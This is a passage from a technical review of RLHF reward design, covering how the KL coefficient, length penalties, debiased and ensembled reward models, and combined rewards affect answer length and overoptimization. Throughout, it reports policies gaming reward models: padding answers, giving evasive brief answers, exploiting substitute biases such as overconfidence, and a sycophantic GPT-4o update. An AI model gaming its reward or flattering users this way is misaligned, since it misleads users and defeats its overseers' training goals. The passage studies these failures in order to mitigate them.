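In the same paper, Shen and colleagues ran PPO at β = 0.05 on three 7-billion-parameter models, and answers to general requests became 2%, 7% and 34% longer. β alone is therefore not enough to predict answer length.

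### Why β is a blunt control

For the ideal policy, a short derivation shows what β does to length. Let f(y) be any measurable feature of an answer, such as its number of tokens. The ideal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Differentiating the average of f with respect to 1/β gives

d E[f] / d(1/β) = E[f × r] − E[f] × E[r] = Cov(f, r)

where the averages run over the policy's own answers to one prompt. Lowering β therefore moves length in whichever direction the reward favours. In the three-answer example from the first section, the covariance between length and reward at β = 1 is about 70. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises 1/β by 1, and the average answer grew by 72 tokens, close to what the formula predicts.

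The formula also applies to accuracy, politeness, layout or anything else that varies with the reward. Raising β reduces all these changes together, each according to its covariance with the reward. If the reward model favours both correct answers and padded ones, a higher β reduces the gain in correctness along with the padding.

The sign of the covariance depends on the reward model, so some rewards shorten answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO with that model did not lengthen answers. Refusals are short and often harmless. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward that penalized false statements. At β = 0.001, the policy earned high scores with brief, uninformative answers, which gave it few chances to make a false statement. With that reward, a higher β would limit how much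 answers shorten.

**Longer answers can incur a larger KL penalty** because the penalty is a sum over tokens. Suppose the policy drifts by an average of 0.05 nats per token, a figure invented for illustration. The 130 extra tokens on WebGPT then add 6.5 nats, which would subtract 0.26 points of reward at β = 0.04 and 0.78 at β = 0.12. Standard PPO raised the WebGPT reward by only 0.7 to 0.8 points, so the extra length would no longer be worthwhile at the higher β. On RLCD, 35 extra tokens would subtract 0.21 points at β = 0.12, while the reward rose by about 1 point. The penalty on extra length would thus be larger relative to the reward gain on WebGPT, which may explain why the same β shortened answers there and not on RLCD.

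The KL penalty depends on drift from the SFT model, however, and a policy can write longer answers with very little drift. Suppose the SFT model would end its answer with probability 0.3 after each sentence, and the policy learns to continue almost every time. Each decision to continue adds log(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats. If the policy writes the sentences as the SFT model would, their tokens add nothing. Six more sentences then add 2.1 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.26 points at β = 0.12 and 0.09 at β = 0.04. A reward model with even a moderate length bias can easily add more than that to the score.

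Some implementations average the KL penalty over an answer's tokens instead of summing it. Long answers then no longer get a larger penalty just for having more tokens, so changing β affects length even less.

**KL distance is also a poor measure of where the reward model can be trusted.** In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their reward model with a larger gold model. They separated answers in which every token was plausible, in context, under the reward model's training data from answers with at least one implausible token. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons involving the first kind of answer and 58% involving the second. A KL limit doesn't account for this difference, so it can block a useful change that the reward model scores accurately while allowing a smaller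 change that the reward model scores inaccurately.

Dai and colleagues instead lowered the value model's estimates only for the implausible tokens. Their policy could then drift further from its starting point without overoptimizing than policies trained with a KL penalty.

### Other changes to PPO

Singhal and colleagues also tried three changes to PPO that left the reward model alone.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
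|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Length penalty | Reward did not rise | Reward did not rise | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Dropping long samples | 127 tokens, 48% | Reward did not rise | Reward did not rise |

Reward scaling subtracts a running mean from the scores and divides them by a running standard deviation, σ. Singhal and colleagues noticed that σ stayed fairly constant during training, so scaling may be largely equivalent to multiplying β by σ. On WebGPT, its results resemble those at β = 0.12. The difference in win rates, 49% against 45%, could easily be due to chance, since the standard error on 500 prompts is about 2 points.

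The length penalty changes the reward to

R′ = R + (1 − length / N) × σ

with N set near the SFT model's average length. On WebGPT N was 100, so every 100 tokens cost a full standard deviation of reward. That may have cancelled most of what the policy could gain, given how closely the reward followed length. A larger N makes the penalty gentler. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which uses this penalty as a baseline for PPO, sets N to 250 for dialogue and 100 for summaries.

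The code dropped long samples by replacing any answer more than about 24 tokens over N with a randomly chosen one from the same batch. Training then never reinforced the long answers, but it also lost many examples the policy could learn from.

None of these methods brought answers back to the SFT model's length, and all of them lowered the reward. If a length penalty stops the reward from rising at all, the policy probably has few ways to raise it other than writing longer answers. That is a reason to check the preference data.

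### Changing the preference data

The preference data favoured long answers only mildly. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference in 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. The reward models still learned a strong length bias, which Singhal and colleagues measured by sampling eight answers to each prompt and correlating the answers' reward scores with their lengths.

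To find out why, they trained the reward models for five epochs and recorded how much higher the model scored the preferred answer in each comparison. For most comparisons this gap stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one where the gap was large, and the shorter one where the model was confidently wrong. The model had apparently learned a rule about length from a small number of easy comparisons and then applied it everywhere. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate, so size did not seem to be the main problem.

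Singhal and colleagues tried three remedies. **Balancing** removes comparisons until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. **Truncation** keeps about half the comparisons, those on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. **Augmentation** adds 25% more comparisons, each pairing an answer to the prompt with a good answer to a different prompt. The off-topic answer is labeled as worse, which trains the reward model to favor relevance.

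Each cell lists the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, followed by the correlation between its scores and length.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Truncated | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Augmented | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

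Only augmentation reduced the correlation without lowering accuracy. Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the resulting model was barely better than chance. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation, even though the data no longer favoured long answers.

Policies trained against these reward models had the following average lengths and win rates against standard PPO:

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
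|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Not run | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
| Truncated | 141 tokens, 44% | 244 tokens, 44% | 97 tokens, 50% |
| Augmented | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |

The balanced Stack reward model gave the best result in the study. The policy trained with it wrote answers 27% shorter than the SFT model's, and the panel still preferred them to standard PPO's much longer ones. Yet this reward model was 8 points less accurate than the standard one on held-out comparisons, so such accuracy is a poor guide to which reward model will train the better policy.

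A reward model's correlation with length is not a reliable guide to how long the policy's answers will become. The augmented RLCD model had a weaker correlation with length than the standard model, yet its policy wrote longer answers (112 tokens against 94). Among Shen and colleagues' three reward models, the one with the weakest correlation (0.18) went with the 34% growth in length, and the one with the strongest (0.39) went with the 2% growth. The correlation is measured on one set of answers, but PPO soon produces different ones, so length needs watching throughout the run.

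Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or PPO, also lengthened answers on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. This is further evidence that much of the problem comes from the preference data.

### Length growth in newer models

Answers still grow in more recent experiments, but by very different amounts. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO with a learned reward doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) counted the models' reasoning as well as the answer and saw growth of only about 10%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens for Qwen3-4B and from 6,571 to 7,199 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Part of the difference may come from the reward model.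 Developers have trained some recent reward models to have no length bias, including the family that Weng and colleagues used (*One Bias After Another*, 2026).

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) at T-Tech ran the clearest recent test of β. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, they trained Qwen3-8B to handle requests from the company's internal applications. When they used GRPO with the reward model's score alone, the policy learned to ask itself extra questions and answer them. They added a penalty for answers longer than a larger model's answer to the same prompt, then raised β from 0.001 to 0.01.

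| | Public benchmark | Company requests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1,388 tokens, score 74.9 | 308 tokens, score 54.8 |
| GRPO with length penalty | 1,274 tokens, score 82.7 | 362 tokens, score 59.1 |
| The same, with β ten times higher | 1,220 tokens, score 86.0 | 320 tokens, score 58.3 |

Raising the KL coefficient β tenfold shortened answers by only 4% on the public benchmark and 12% on company requests. It was still worth doing, because at the lower β the reward had kept rising after benchmark quality stopped improving. In this recipe, the length penalty had most of the effect on length, and β mainly limited overoptimization.

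Changing the reward model had a larger effect on answers to company requests. In a 32-billion-parameter version, when Tsymboi and colleagues added the company's own comparisons to the reward model's training data, these answers averaged 362 tokens instead of 286 and scored slightly lower. Answer length on the public benchmark did not change.

These experiments used GRPO or similar methods, so they are imperfect evidence about PPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) points out that GRPO spreads an answer's advantage evenly over its tokens. A long bad answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so training can lengthen answers even when the reward model has no length bias.

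PPO may have a similar fault. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when code averages PPO's loss over an answer's tokens, a negative reward produces a smaller loss for a longer answer. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a team whose scores are mostly negative could shift them upward and check whether answers still get longer. This can't fully explain Singhal and colleagues' results, because rewards on RLCD averaged 4.4 before PPO and answers still became 59% longer.

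### When longer answers are better

Some of the added length is useful. People may reasonably prefer an answer that explains more, and Singhal and colleagues describe many of the longer answers as more informative. One WebGPT prompt asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups, while the policy after PPO correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and went through the other options. But when someone asked why adults don't roll out of bed, PPO turned a one-sentence answer into a long paragraph that repeated itself and digressed into medical conditions.

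The length-only experiment also suggests that the judges' preferences depended on more than length. On WebGPT, the policy trained with length as its reward and a KL penalty averaged 118 tokens and beat the SFT model 56% of the time. The longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time.

More recent work gives a rough estimate of how much of the length is unnecessary. Weng and colleagues calculated each answer's advantage from quality alone, then gave a bonus to the shorter answers among those with a positive advantage. Their policies' answers were about 32% shorter than those of policies trained only for quality, while keeping 98% to 102% of the improvement in benchmark scores. Two other methods, which included length in the reward, kept only 68% to 76% of the improvement at similar lengths.

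*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the source of one of those two methods, reports no such loss. Its policy averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training, and its benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The two results are compatible because Weng and colleagues shortened answers by about a quarter from their original length. Preventing growth may therefore cause little loss, while cutting answers below their starting length is riskier.

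A length penalty can also do damage that a general quality score does not show. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO at β = 0.02 and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Answers got shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice scores did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the harm. Lamparth and colleagues explain that after one feature the reward model favours is removed, the policy can still exploit other features correlated with it.

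Before shortening answers, a team should therefore read a sample of the long ones and decide whether the extra text is padding. If it is, a reward model built to resist length bias is a better remedy than a higher β. Win rates that control for length can then help show whether the shorter answers are still as good, and a separate test of factual accuracy can detect the kind of harm that Lamparth and colleagues found.

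## Designing the reward model to control behaviour

Raising β limits every change the reward model encourages, good or bad. Changing the reward model is more selective, because a team can try to remove one fault and keep the rest of the score. To reduce length bias, for example, a team can change how it trains the reward model, correct the scores of a finished one, or add a length term to the reward during PPO.

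### Taking length out of the score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two output layers, or heads, instead of one. One head gives a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L, and training fits their sum to people's choices with the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Two extra terms in the loss keep the heads apart:

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

|W_Q · W_L|

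The first term is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score follows length perfectly. The second pushes the heads' weight vectors, W_Q and W_L, towards a right angle, so that the heads rely on different features of the answer. Setting W_Q to zero would satisfy both terms without the model learning anything about quality, so the code normalizes the vectors. PPO then uses only the quality score, r_Q.

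The researchers trained this reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. The rank correlation between its score and response length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data, accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points.

The accuracy figures also suggest that some length bias remained. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still worse than chance, where they had preferred the shorter one. This may be because the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, so the quality head can still give a higher score to the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

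To test the reward model in PPO, the researchers trained Vicuna-7B under many settings and compared policies whose answers had similar lengths, so that a judge's length bias would not determine the result. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated the policies trained on r_Q above those trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the latter had reward clipping, a length penalty and more tuning. Eight college students who compared answers of similar length agreed with GPT-4.

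A team that cannot retrain its reward model can correct the scores afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of the answer's quality and a bias that depends only on length. They score a large set of answers, use local regression to fit a curve of average score against length, and subtract the curve from the scores. Local regression estimates the average at each length mainly from answers of similar length, so the bias need not follow a straight line.

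Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to a 600-character answer and 2.0 to one of 1,800 characters. If answers of those lengths average 0.9 and 2.1, subtracting the averages gives corrected scores of 0.3 and −0.1, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

Across 33 reward models, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a simple length penalty, it raised scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward model accuracy, by 3.1 points on average. Computing it for 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

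The method assumes that true quality is the same, on average, at every length. Where longer answers really are better, it subtracts some of the score they get for quality along with the bias. Huang, Qiu and colleagues trained policies on the corrected scores with DPO rather than PPO. Compared with uncorrected scores, the corrected scores raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 7 points for Gemma-2-9B. In PPO, a curve fitted to the SFT model's answers would go out of date as the policy changed, so the team would have to refit it during the run.

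An explicit length penalty needs no curve, but its strength is hard to set. Huang, Qiu and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character from every reward model's scores. Because those scores had different scales, the penalty made some models favour short answers and had no useful effect on others.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* multiplies instead of subtracting:

R′ = R / (1 + α × length / average length)

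The average is over the answers that GRPO samples for one prompt. With α = 0.33, the value used in the paper, an answer of half the average length keeps 86% of its reward and one of twice the average keeps 60%. The shorter answer therefore scores 0.23 points higher if both start with a reward of 0.9, but only 0.03 higher if both start with 0.1. This means a bad answer gains little by being short, whereas a subtracted penalty favours brevity equally whatever the answer's quality. In the paper's tests, subtraction shortened answers quickly and lowered the task reward at every strength tried.

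The formula works only with rewards of zero or more. Dividing a negative reward by a larger number brings it closer to zero, which would favour longer answers.

To choose α, the researchers imagined an answer with the group's highest reward and average length. They took the largest α at which such an answer would still score at least the group's mean in 99.9% of groups, so that the correction would rarely discourage a typical good answer. These are the results for two Qwen3 models trained with GRPO, not PPO:

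| Model and chat benchmark | Before training | Plain GRPO | GRPO with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 tokens, score 77.2 | 2,343 tokens, score 90.6 | 1,178 tokens, score 92.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 tokens, score 50.2 | 1,670 tokens, score 53.5 | 765 tokens, score 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 tokens, score 66.6 | 2,374 tokens, score 85.8 | 1,377 tokens, score 85.9 |
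| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 tokens, score 40.1 | 1,993 tokens, score 33.9 | 859 tokens, score 44.1 |

The rescaling prevented nearly all the growth in the larger model and most of it in the smaller one, without lowering scores on these benchmarks. PPO usually samples one answer per prompt, so it has no group average. A team using PPO would need a different reference, such as the length of the SFT model's answer to the same prompt, and these results don't show how well that would work.

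### Removing one bias can strengthen another

The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested had side effects on confidence and accuracy. They call this reward bias substitution, because the policy responds to the correction by exploiting a different fault. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points per 100 tokens, the averages over four random seeds changed as follows:

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
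|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The covariance formula from the previous section shows how this can happen. As β falls, each feature of the answers changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward. Suppose that length and confidence each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5, because short answers leave out caveats. Suppose also that the reward is length + 0.5 × confidence. The covariance of confidence with the reward is then −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so training makes answers longer but does not change their confidence. If we remove length from the reward, the covariance becomes 0.5. Training then increases confidence, because the bias towards length no longer cancels out the reward model's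 unchanged preference for confidence.

The experiment shows that the penalty did harm, but it is weaker evidence of how. Shorter answers may contain less working, which could lower accuracy even if the policy gained nothing from sounding confident. The experiment also covers only one small policy and one reward model.

A benchmark of fixed answers cannot detect the problem, because it tests the reward model on text that the trained policy may never write. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that have the same reward model, correction and benchmark data, and differ only in the reference model. The correction succeeds fully in the first case, succeeds but shifts another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third and lowers true quality in the fourth. Every possible benchmark score is identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes each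 answer's true quality. The proof does not show how often benchmarks miss such differences in practice.

They also retested the calibration of Huang, Qiu and colleagues on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, though, the four strongest reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers after calibration, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original length bias, whatever its direction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five gave higher scores to longer answers after calibration. When one of them was used to pick the best of several answers, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. PPO learns from how the reward compares with the value model's forecast for that prompt, so removing a correlation across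 prompts is the wrong correction for it.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward or preference biases and found that none had been evaluated with enough measurements to rule out substitution. Evaluations of twelve methods showed that a trained policy improved, but did not report the other features that might have changed.

To test a corrected reward model, a team should optimize against both it and the uncorrected model, using best-of-n sampling or a short PPO run. It should then compare the outputs for length, stated confidence, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and factual accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two reference models from different families.

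The correction can also change the scale of the scores. On WebGPT, the scores from Singhal and colleagues' reward model had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so a linear length term accounts for about half their variance (0.72² = 0.52). Removing that term leaves scores that vary less, so the same β restrains the policy more strongly. A team that doesn't rescale the scores could mistake the effect of a stronger KL penalty for that of the correction.

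### Guarding against reward model error

Length corrections deal with a known fault. An ensemble of reward models that score the same answer can also catch some faults that nobody has identified, if the models disagree about them.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst case), and the mean minus λ times the variance. Here is an invented example with λ = 0.5:

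| | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Answer that fools one model | 4.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

The mean still favours the answer that fools one model. The other two rules favour the ordinary answer.

Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and proxy reward models that mostly had 44 million parameters. In some experiments, they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people.

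With best-of-n sampling and noisy labels, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Taking the mean of the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization, but taking the worst case or penalizing variance did not. With PPO and no KL penalty, the worst-case and variance rules only reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. Eliminating it with a single reward model required β = 0.2, twenty times as much, and the policy then improved much less.

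The ensemble and the KL penalty work well together because the ensemble lowers the reward for answers on which its models disagree, and a small β is then enough to handle the remaining problems. Ensembles of four and five models did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Using an ensemble also gave a further improvement on top of larger reward models and more data, although the largest reward model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

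An ensemble does not protect against a fault that all its members share, such as a length bias learned from the same labels. This fits a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited in *ODIN*, that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

Scoring every answer with five models also takes more memory and time. To reduce both, Ramé and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights into one, so that PPO runs only one reward model. According to *ODIN*, the averaged model is more robust on answers unlike its training data. However, it gives only one score per answer, so it can't show disagreement between models, and the worst-case and variance rules can't be used.

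Another safeguard is to limit the reward for any one answer. The simplest version clips the score to between −c and c. In the *ODIN* experiments, a suitable c improved PPO policies at lengths close to the SFT model's, but c = 1 could prevent the policy from learning from its best answers. A smaller PPO clip range had raised the best win score at a given length by about 2.5 points, but once the researchers also clipped rewards, they could no longer find a simple rule for choosing that range.

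A smooth bound avoids the sudden cut-off. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* uses a version from Fu and colleagues (2025):

R = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

where y_ref is a fixed reference answer to the same prompt and σ is the logistic function. On the Bradley-Terry scale, R is the predicted probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference answer. An answer that scores level with the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98. Raising an already high score by another 2 points adds less than 0.02, so exploiting the reward model soon stops paying.

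Such a bound changes how strongly a given β constrains the policy. A policy that starts level with the reference answers can gain at most 0.5 in reward. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty exceeds that gain once the KL distance passes 10 nats, so a team that adopts the bound should repeat the β sweep.

### Combining several rewards

Many projects use a weighted sum of several rewards, for example for helpfulness, safety and style. If one reward has a standard deviation of 3 and another 0.5, equal weights give the first 36 times as much variance as the second. Rescaling each reward to a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers makes the weights easier to interpret.

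A new reward signal can weaken the influence of existing ones, as may have happened in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals, but does not name the algorithm. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The model began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

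OpenAI calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the new signal's effect. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

A modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main reward model scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 1 point ahead. With weights of 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on user ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.10. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by exp(gap/β). At β = 0.02, the first set of weights multiplies the odds in favour of the honest answer by 12, and the second multiplies the odds in favour of the flattering answer by 148.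 A team that adds a signal or changes a weight should therefore test the combined reward as if it were new.

Another problem with fixed weights is that each reward can stop tracking quality at a different time. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each reward a target instead of a weight. The target, called a proxy point, is the value beyond which a higher reward goes with lower quality.

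They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how much the wording overlapped with a human reply, and the other measured whether the model's reply had the same intent as the human's, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging other automatic measures of wording and variety. To find the proxy points, they ran PPO on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and recorded the reward value at which quality peaked. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks, so they fitted a surface to all the runs and took its highest point.

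The method that performed best keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while requiring each reward to equal its target θ_i. In each update, PPO tries to increase

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ ξ_i × (E[r_i] − θ_i)

and the code then adjusts the weights ξ_i. A weight rises while its reward is below target and falls while it is above. It can become negative, in which case training pushes an excessive reward back down.

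With one reward and a positive weight ξ, dividing the expression by ξ gives the usual RLHF objective with β = 1/ξ, apart from a constant. The method therefore adjusts β automatically, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does, but it does so to hold the reward, rather than the KL distance, at a target.

Over five random seeds, this method reached higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, given the same number of tuning runs. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results, as did targets that ignored the correlation between the rewards. A variant that maximized the rewards and used the targets only as upper limits did less well, probably because its training was less stable.

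Finding the targets normally takes several runs, but Moskovitz and colleagues also let a search algorithm adjust them during a single run twice as long as usual, and the policy still performed well. Every version needs some measure of true quality during training. The experiments are early evidence for the method because they used only a small model, two rewards and no human ratings. Dai and colleagues later adapted the method to a single learned reward model by setting one target for its score.

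### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy very slowly. PPO learns from differences between the rewards of the answers the policy writes, so it has little to learn from if those answers all get nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these differences with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores among a policy's own answers to one prompt.

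Suppose a policy gives a poor answer with probability 0.60, a good one with probability 0.399 and an excellent one with probability 0.001. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and 2. Two reward models score them on the same range:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for poor / good / excellent | 0 / 0.02 / 2 | 0 / 2 / 1 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.004 | 0.96 |
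| Training signal for the good answer | 0.004 | 0.48 |
| Training signal for the excellent answer | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Initial rate of increase in true quality | 0.0024 | 0.23 |

In the simple case where each answer has its own logit and β = 0, the training signal for an answer is the gradient of the average reward with respect to its logit. This equals the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average score. Model A gives the excellent answer a very high score, but the policy almost never writes that answer, so the score has little effect. Model A also gives the two common answers nearly the same score. True quality therefore rises about 100 times faster at first under Model B, despite Model B's mistake.

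Model B loses its advantage if training runs long enough. The answer it scores highest has a quality of 1, so a long run would end there, while a long enough run with Model A would end at an answer with a quality of 2.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The same lower bound applies to raising true quality as well as the proxy reward.

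They then trained Pythia-2.8B, using a strong reward model as the true reward and several others as proxies. The training method was related to PPO but used a leave-one-out baseline instead of a value model. They first put all the reward models' scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without separating the answers any better.

One proxy ranked all answers exactly as the true reward did but with smaller gaps between them, so it was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11. It raised true quality much more slowly than proxies with variances above 0.6, although those ranked only two-thirds of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. In the first few epochs, some proxies did better than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, quality under the proxies levelled off sooner and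 sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not be typical.

High variance in a reward model's scores does not help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most but did not produce the largest gain in true quality, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies. Policies trained with more accurate reward models generally reached a given level of quality at a smaller KL distance.

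Some of the safeguards described above can reduce reward variance. With the smooth bound, answers that score 4 and 6 points above the reference get rewards of 0.982 and 0.998, so a policy that already beats the reference answers has little to learn from. Reference answers that are harder to beat would restore the differences in reward.

A team can check for the problem before training by sampling about ten answers to each of several hundred prompts and comparing the variance within prompts to the variance across them. If the within-prompt share is small, the choice of training data for the reward model can help. Razin and colleagues varied the proportion of prompts whose comparisons came from the policy's own answers, with the rest coming from other models:

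| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Going from 0% to 75% doubled the reward variance and lowered accuracy on other models' answers by 3 points. Going from 75% to 100% brought almost no further benefit on the policy's own answers and lowered accuracy on other models' answers by another 10 points. A mixture is therefore safer, because PPO will move the policy away from the answers it gave when the team collected the comparisons.

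## Repeating the fine-tuning over several rounds

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, and PPO moves the policy's answers away from that data. Many teams therefore collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, train a new reward model and run PPO again. Researchers call this iterated RLHF, and each cycle is a round. Repetition usually helps, but in the experiments so far the gains shrank after about three rounds. Resetting the reference model between rounds can hide how far the policy has drifted in total.

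### Why a reward model goes stale

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of a reward model badly misjudging an answer that its data barely covers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third answer wins its single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If the third answer wins, raising its score always improves the fit, so a fully trained reward model ranks it far above the best answer, and PPO trains the policy toward it. Real networks don't produce infinite scores, but during training the policy often starts to write answers that the SFT model rarely wrote, and the first batch of comparisons contains few of those.

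*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that collecting more comparisons of the SFT model's answers does not solve the problem. No reward model matches people's preferences exactly everywhere, so training finds the one that fits best on the answers in the data. Once the policy writes different answers, a different reward model would fit better, and even unlimited data from the SFT model would not lead to it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says that the reward model's errors tend to appear at high rewards, because the initial model's answers mostly have low rewards.

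Ackermann and colleagues propose retraining the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. For answers a and b, the weight is

π(a) × π(b) / [π_SFT(a) × π_SFT(b)]

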